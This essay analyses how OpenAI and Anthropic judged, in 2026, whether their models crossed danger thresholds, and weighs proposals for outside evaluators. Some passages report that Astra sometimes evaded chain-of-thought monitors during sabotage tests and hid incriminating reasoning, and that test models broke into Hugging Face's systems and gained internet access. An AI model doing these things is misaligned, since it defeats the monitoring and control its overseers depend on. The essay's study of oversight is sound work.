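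## OpenAI and the first "Critical" rating

OpenAI mostly tests its own models, and its leaders decide what the results mean, whereas a sports federation that sends its samples to an outside laboratory gives up some control over the result. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached "Critical", its highest danger level, for cybersecurity. It had never given a model that rating before. The announcement came 26 days after the company first concluded that Astra might have reached that level, and two days before it released the model.

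### Who gives the verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a release, staff run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as having experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. It then recommends what to do next, and the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the advice.

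The group has little independence. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and may decide without it, so it cannot "filibuster". Leaders can therefore restrict a model without waiting for the group, but they can also release one. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Like the chief executive in the plant-closure model, the committee has authority but gets most of its facts from the people it oversees.

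OpenAI set no deadline for any of these steps. Leaders can ask the group to handle an urgent report on a "fast track", but that has no deadline either. If leaders were content to wait, the group could delay a verdict for months by requesting more research.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

For cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It might do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws.

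A model meets the tougher Critical standard if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and write working attacks that use them, with the right tools and no human help. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and secure handling during development. A model that OpenAI rates Critical, or forecasts will become Critical, also needs stronger safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

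In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified safeguards for Critical models, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, objected that the company had yet to work out its response to Critical abilities. Rating a model Critical before the safeguards existed would have stopped all work on it, whereas the same rating afterwards would be much less disruptive. OpenAI therefore had a reason to delay the verdict until the safeguards were finished.

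### From the first warning to release

By early August 2026 OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure. During a test of hacking ability, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test. After the break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part.

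The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's posts. Its August 7 notice dates the first conclusion to the previous night, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to August 7.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, evening | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra | 0 |
| August 7 | It tells the public and pauses internal Astra work that lacks stricter controls | 1 |
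| August 18 | It reports that many Astra workloads are still paused and that its largest planned training run is on hold | 12 |
| August 28 | It restarts a large training run that it had paused | 22 |
| September 1 | It rates Astra Critical and calls the safeguards good enough for release | 26 |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra | 28 |
| December 1 | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes results that support the rating | 117 |

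OpenAI moved quickly at first, basing its August conclusion on tests from the previous few days and announcing it within a day. In 2007 S&P took 11 days just to announce that it was speeding up its tougher mortgage criteria. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI's August assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

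### What OpenAI allowed in the open weeks

The public could not use Astra while the question was open. Work inside OpenAI continued if it met the new security rules. These required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by the model, and network controls meant to stop a single break-in from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model. It moved safety research into the new environments first, so other Astra work waited longer.

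Until August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. It then began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, such as those for running code or browsing the web. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity as it wrote and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

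For the most serious alarms, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work. This was a small deemed verdict, because uncertainty at the deadline counted against the model. OpenAI had no such deadline for deciding whether Astra itself was Critical.

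OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, adds that Astra models had to pass tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before staff could use them as coding agents. At first only limited internal use was possible.

These controls had a weakness because the monitors relied partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. It was also less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. In tests without such instructions, Astra broke security restrictions less often than the older model, so the weakness may have mattered little in August, but monitoring did not guarantee safety.

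It is also hard to say how many of the restrictions resulted from the doubts about Astra's rating. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI gave both events as reasons for tightening its rules. Without the break-in, the same doubts might have led to a milder response.

### The case that the provisional measure worked

On a favourable reading, OpenAI did roughly what a good rule would require. It announced its doubts before it had resolved them and restricted the model while it kept testing. It would not release Astra until the testing was finished, so each extra week also cost it sales. S&P, by contrast, kept earning fees on new deals while its old ratings stayed in place.

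The later tests seem to have added real evidence. OpenAI built its second test from software flaws from June to August 2026, so it can't have completed the test long before the first notice. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended web browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control. Those results bear much more directly on the definition of Critical than a benchmark score does.

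OpenAI could also have defended a lower rating. Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". One browser and one operating system are also arguably not "many" systems. OpenAI did not use these points to stay at High.

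### The case that the verdict waited for the safeguards

The less favourable reading is based on the timing of the final verdict. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so the company never had a model it had publicly rated Critical without protections it considered adequate. It had also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra four days before the verdict.

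This order of events suited OpenAI. A final verdict on August 7 would have triggered the rule to halt development until Critical standards existed. While the answer was still "cannot rule out", some of Astra's training and testing went on. OpenAI said the restart came only after it had put new safety requirements in place. That fits the rule's purpose, but OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged that it had met them and chose when to give the rating that made them compulsory. On August 18 it was still promising to revise the framework, which it had once expected to do before any model came this close.

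An earlier verdict might have changed less than this suggests. OpenAI could have declared Astra Critical on August 7 and used the controls it introduced anyway as its Critical standard. The paused jobs would have stayed paused, and the compliant ones might have resumed within days. In that case the formal delay did the public very little harm, because the provisional measure had most of the effects a verdict would have had.

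Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether OpenAI delayed its verdict, because the company has not given the dates of its decisive tests. If Astra first completed the browser attack on August 10, for example, the final verdict came 22 days after OpenAI had strong evidence, but if it first did so on August 30, the gap was two days. Outsiders would also need to know when the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation and when OpenAI's leaders accepted it.

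There is a similar gap before August 6. Astra could have had the ability for some time before anyone ran the right test. OpenAI reached its first conclusion soon after seeing the results, but that doesn't show how long Astra had already had the ability.

The favourable reading explains the first day well, and nothing public contradicts it for the following weeks. But it relies on OpenAI's own account of what it did. The restrictions also provided most of the protection, so a company that was as slow to reach a verdict but didn't impose them would deserve much less credit.

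### What the British tests add

A later test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

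*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The test is limited as evidence because AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The older model still failed, so the network was not easy. AISI's test and OpenAI's browser test together make it more likely that the September verdict was correct, although Irregular's result leaves some doubt.

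This case can't show whether the verdict was prompt. AISI published its results 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It tested a newer model from November 10 to 13, before that model's launch, but published 18 days after testing ended, when the model was already on sale. OpenAI had rated the newer model Critical at launch, so the wait probably did little harm. If OpenAI had called it safe, a public correction would have come about two weeks after the launch.

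### When a high rating helps sales

A downgrade makes a bond harder to sell, but a "Critical" rating signals to customers that a model is unusually powerful. OpenAI opened its release announcement by calling Astra its most capable widely available model and the first to reach Critical. Its warning about automated attacks also advertised tools to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, days after the August notice, the company introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security professionals. Many of them had been frustrated by how often AI models refused their requests.

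Caution can also be good publicity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the August slowdown as part of OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic, which argued that its own guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company was stopping all work.

In the two-threshold model, publicity lowers b, which is what the decider itself loses by acting. A commercial motive can therefore offset a bias towards delay, but it would offset that bias exactly only by luck.

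It probably works better for some dangers than for others. Skill at hacking suggests that a model is good at programming, which customers want. Few customers would want a model because it could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's quick action on Astra is therefore weak evidence of how fast it would act on a threshold with no commercial appeal.

The publicity explanation also has limits, because a company that wanted only attention could have got it while giving up less. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development, restricted its most valuable security functions and spent heavily on monitoring.

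### Earlier decisions on biology and hacking

OpenAI had acted on incomplete evidence before. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it published the safeguards it was preparing. OpenAI later wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

By that standard, August 6 might count as the date of Astra's verdict, since OpenAI's conclusion was "cannot rule out." But OpenAI did not give the Critical rating that day. Treating a model as High on a precautionary basis means adding safeguards before release, while treating Astra as Critical on the same basis could have stopped its development. OpenAI wanted more proof for the rating with the more serious consequence. Either honest caution or the bias in the two-threshold model could explain this.

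Cybersecurity at first followed a similar path to biology. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

The framework left room for argument about what a High cybersecurity rating required. One part requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' wishes, before large-scale internal use of any model with that rating. But the accompanying description of the danger refers to models that can also work for long periods without human direction. A developer could cite that passage to argue that a High model without such independence needs less protection. This dispute could delay safeguards even if the rating is issued on time.

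California's AI law makes the wording more important. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under that law, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its highest cyber tier almost the same way the *Preparedness Framework* defines Critical. But the promise to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI might not violate the law if it broke that promise.

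### Review before staff use

More incidents followed Astra's release. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It had also stopped internal use of another new model after earlier incidents. OpenAI said in a post about models that work for long periods that it then rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each permitted can cause harm together.

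The company later turned several of these emergency measures into standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires the model to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. Models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

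The review reverses the default for staff use, so OpenAI now has more reason to approve a model too soon than too late, and OpenAI still makes that decision. The rule does less to discourage delay before the first review, because researchers can keep training and testing the model until then.

On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot that places outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors working on site could learn when a decisive result arrived, which nobody outside the company could establish for Astra. But they are assigned to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

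## Anthropic and the thresholds it rewrote

The dispute over Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is mainly about whether the company moved the threshold, whereas the dispute over Astra is about when OpenAI reached its verdict. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes a dated log of the changes, so outsiders can compare each revision with what was happening to its models at the time.

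### A precaution in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. These safeguards tighten security against theft and add classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could.

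This followed from a rule Anthropic had adopted in October 2024. According to the log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt about that distance counted against the model.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded attacks by all other sophisticated insiders and by any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That is reasonable, but the timing suited Anthropic, which was about to have to meet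 the standard. In the two-threshold model, the change lowered b, the cost of a "yes", without changing the threshold. It may have helped the verdict arrive on time while slightly weakening protection.

The safeguards also had gaps after the announcement. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company later disclosed that these classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

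### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching its threshold for AI that does AI research. Since March 2025, this threshold had consisted of two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and show how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced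 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was much of the work it would have had to do if the model had crossed that level.

Fourteen days later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level. It also replaced the old promise with three weaker ones:

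- Recommendations for the whole industry, describing the case for safety that a developer should be able to make at each threshold. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them alone.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, such as better security. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as firm commitments.
- Risk Reports, every three to six months, which describe the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them.

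Anthropic gave two main reasons. It could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would then be enough, and it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The second argument can make a large difference. In the earlier worked example, each week of acting cost $10 million and prevented $100 million of harm. If rivals would cause 80% of that harm anyway, a week's pause prevents only $20 million, and the probability at which society should act rises from 10% to 50%. But the company that would lose by pausing also supplies the estimate of what its rivals would do.

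Anthropic retained a promise for cases where this argument fails. If it has built or will soon build a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in that position, and it may continue while that remains unclear.

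Critics charge that Anthropic dropped its commitment just as it began to constrain the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the point of such policies was to agree in advance what would happen if a model crossed a line. He now expects that if a model crosses a line but does not seem dangerous, its developer will change the line or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks this should require a much stronger justification when a decision is pending.

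Anthropic must have been drafting such a large rewrite before February 10, so it was probably not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen. But it already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. One change by 2026 was that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Its motive can't be established from the public record, but a finding that a model has crossed a threshold usually no longer forces Anthropic to pause, as it once could have.

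### How the thresholds moved

The log also records several changes to the thresholds themselves.

| Effective | Version | Change | Effect on a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without help prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | Costs less |
| February 24, 2026 | 3.0 | The lower research threshold disappears | Later |
| April 2, 2026 | 3.1 | "Doubling" refers to the progress of AI models, not to researchers' productivity | Later, on one reading of 3.0 |
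| May 26, 2026 | 3.3 | For novel weapons, a model must replace scarce experts, not just help significantly, but the harm need only match Covid-19, not far exceed it | Unclear |
| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI | Later |

Anthropic describes the April revision as mostly a clarification, and each change has a plausible technical reason. Still, most of the changes delay a "yes" or reduce what it would require of Anthropic. One difference has the opposite effect, because version 3.0 based the answer on what a single model could do, while version 3.4 also allows a "yes" based on progress that Anthropic only expects.

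Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. A new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. A stock exchange, by comparison, has to submit its rule changes to the SEC.

### What counts as automated research

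Anthropic worries about this threshold because AI that speeds up its own development could bring every other danger sooner. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross it. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects the rate of AI progress doubling, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase.

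A doubled rate means two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in one year.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models improved by at most 10 points a year before AI helped, and now improve by 12 with its help but would improve by 6 without it. AI has doubled the current pace, but 12 is only 1.2 times the old record, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It wants to catch progress that keeps accelerating, and such a trend might merely continue. Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of July 15, a week after the company adopted this wording. No public figures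 show whether the previous wording would have given a different answer.

To reach a verdict, Anthropic has to judge:

- whether its models could do all the work of its research staff, and at what cost;
- which data best measure the overall progress of AI;
- how fast progress would have been without AI's help;
- which earlier period to use for comparison;
- how quickly future models will improve;
- whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, could explain much of the doubling;
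- whether the trend, if it continued, would lead to even faster progress.

Outsiders can't check most of these judgments without Anthropic's internal data.

Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. The estimate uses a scale set out in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the company's own models supplied the ratings.

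This figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the resulting models improve. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the same work would take 74% as long, so the team would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speedup could be much larger. Leading a quarter of the work is also far less than being able to replace the whole staff. The models doing the rating belong to the same family as the model being measured, so an error they share could go unnoticed.

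Researchers' own estimates of their speed are no substitute either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff in informal polls estimated they worked about 12 times as fast with Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster researchers may still have to wait for a training run, and many of their extra experiments may lead nowhere.

### From "not yet" to "met"

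In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

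METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

In May 2025, Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out that a threshold had been crossed. In August 2026, similar uncertainty did not lead it to treat the research threshold as crossed. The new policy had redefined that threshold and counts it as crossed only when Anthropic determines that it is.

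By the autumn the evidence was stronger. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, took this to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Her reading is plausible but not certain, partly because a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase.

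Anthropic gave its own verdict in documents for investors. On October 26, when it filed to sell shares to the public, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the verdict in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

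The verdict came 118 days after July 15, but counting all of that as delay would be unfair. Anthropic may not have crossed the threshold until the autumn, and a verdict based on forecasts can come early. Because expectations count, the important date is when Anthropic first expected its progress to double. Its internal forecasts could show that date, but METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

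The verdict also demanded fairly little of Anthropic. It commits the company to ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and better searches for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. But Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the completion of its jailbreak goal to October 6. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a pause. By lowering b, version 3.0 may have made a prompt "yes" more likely, but it also reduced what the public gains from one. OpenAI's rule to halt development at "Critical" gives the public more from a "yes" but may make a prompt one less likely. The share sale may also have encouraged Anthropic to be candid, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

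### Who can call in an outside reviewer

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain unwelcome news. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that seemed more powerful than any it had released. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses those risks, so a late verdict also postpones the deadline.

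Anthropic's staff write the Risk Reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. An outside review is compulsory only when two conditions hold:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold.
2. The public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can make this finding.

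Outside review therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether a model has reached the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that it hasn't, this rule gives no outsider the right to check.

Since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, or part of one, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for revenue. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

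These powers have limits. A review that the trust requests may stay private, and the trust gets most of its information from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also interprets the share-sale documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Staff who see the full report are another check, because they can object to what the public version omits. In July, citing the need for secrecy, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 employees.

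METR has nevertheless published several reviews, starting in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) found that the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's May review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was more critical. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and noted how heavily the claim relied on unpublished evidence. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

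Two more reviews covered the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The review of the research section followed on November 5, at least 83 days after Anthropic published the report. Under the policy, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days when outside review is compulsory.

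Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its work inside Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. This arrangement avoids the most direct form of issuer-pays. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish from the assessment and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

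Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027. In its list of plans, the company promises outside review once it crosses the research threshold. But the rule requiring review applies to a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and the November verdict was about the company's expected rate of progress. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what that verdict implies.

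## Proposals for an outside body to judge AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders study their models, but each company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. During 2026, developers, officials and legal scholars proposed several outside bodies that could test models or decide whether they could be released. None of the federal plans had become law by early December. The proposals differ most in what happens when the evaluator is late.

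### Federal testing without a timetable

The US government began holding up releases before anyone had agreed on a system for doing so. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. ARI (2026), a policy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

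An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR (2026). The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Pillsbury (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs noted in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that officials were already testing models without finished rules, and he asked for a consistent process.

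When a review has no published criteria, a company can't tell how long it will last or what would end it, so developers had their own reason to want a formal body. By mid-July the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all favoured outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Three plans contain enough detail to compare. On July 14, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas's design for a self-regulatory organisation followed two weeks later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

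| | Hassabis | Thomas | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The developer at first, and the body if a pass becomes compulsory | The body, with appeals to a federal supervisor and the courts | The developer, after CAISI reports |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Computing providers, through a levy | Taxpayers |
| The clock | Up to 30 days before release | None for test results | A deadline set by Congress |
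| If time runs out | Not stated | The developer must keep waiting | The developer may release the model |
| Who gains from delay | Developers while testing is voluntary, then their rivals | Rivals | The developer |

### The standards body and its successor

Hassabis wants a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would set the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangerous abilities, which it would revise perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

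Kahn describes the review as starting at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". A company that handed over its model five days before launch would satisfy Hassabis's wording. Thirty days can be enough when the test already exists. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra 21 days after it started testing. But a test for a new kind of danger could take months to build, as the institute's did.

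The larger gap concerns the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis writes that compulsory testing could quickly follow "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that or by when. Developers who prefer voluntary testing would gain if that verdict came late. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. A law could provide one by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless Congress voted to postpone them.

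The plan changed in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

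In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) describes a proposed body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. When the article was published, nobody had said what the body could do to a company that ignored it.

Such a body would struggle to make a member delay a product. The member could leave, and an agreement among rivals to hold back one company's product might break antitrust law. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, from the history of financial regulation, that self-regulatory organisations can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The companies' new body would have even less supervision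 than the financial organisations Steele discusses.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an evaluator funded by AI developers to a credit rating agency paid by the issuers whose debt it rates. Its three contributors would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only outside money to define "safe" and "tested". That would make it harder for developers to buy a weaker standard.

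### An independent majority and a levy on computing

Thomas has revised his plan so that developers would have less control. In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a board seat for each member company and a budget paid from developers' fees. By July, he wanted the members to elect industry governors and independent governors to outnumber them by two or three. A levy on companies that supply computing power would replace the fees, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share.

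A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas thinks this rule would select people the industry respects. The rule would also let the industry keep out its sharpest critics.

The levy would have to be large enough to pay for good staff. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million a year. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so that sum would cover 100 engineers and leave nothing for computers. He wants the law to set a minimum and a maximum rate, because too little money would slow the tests.

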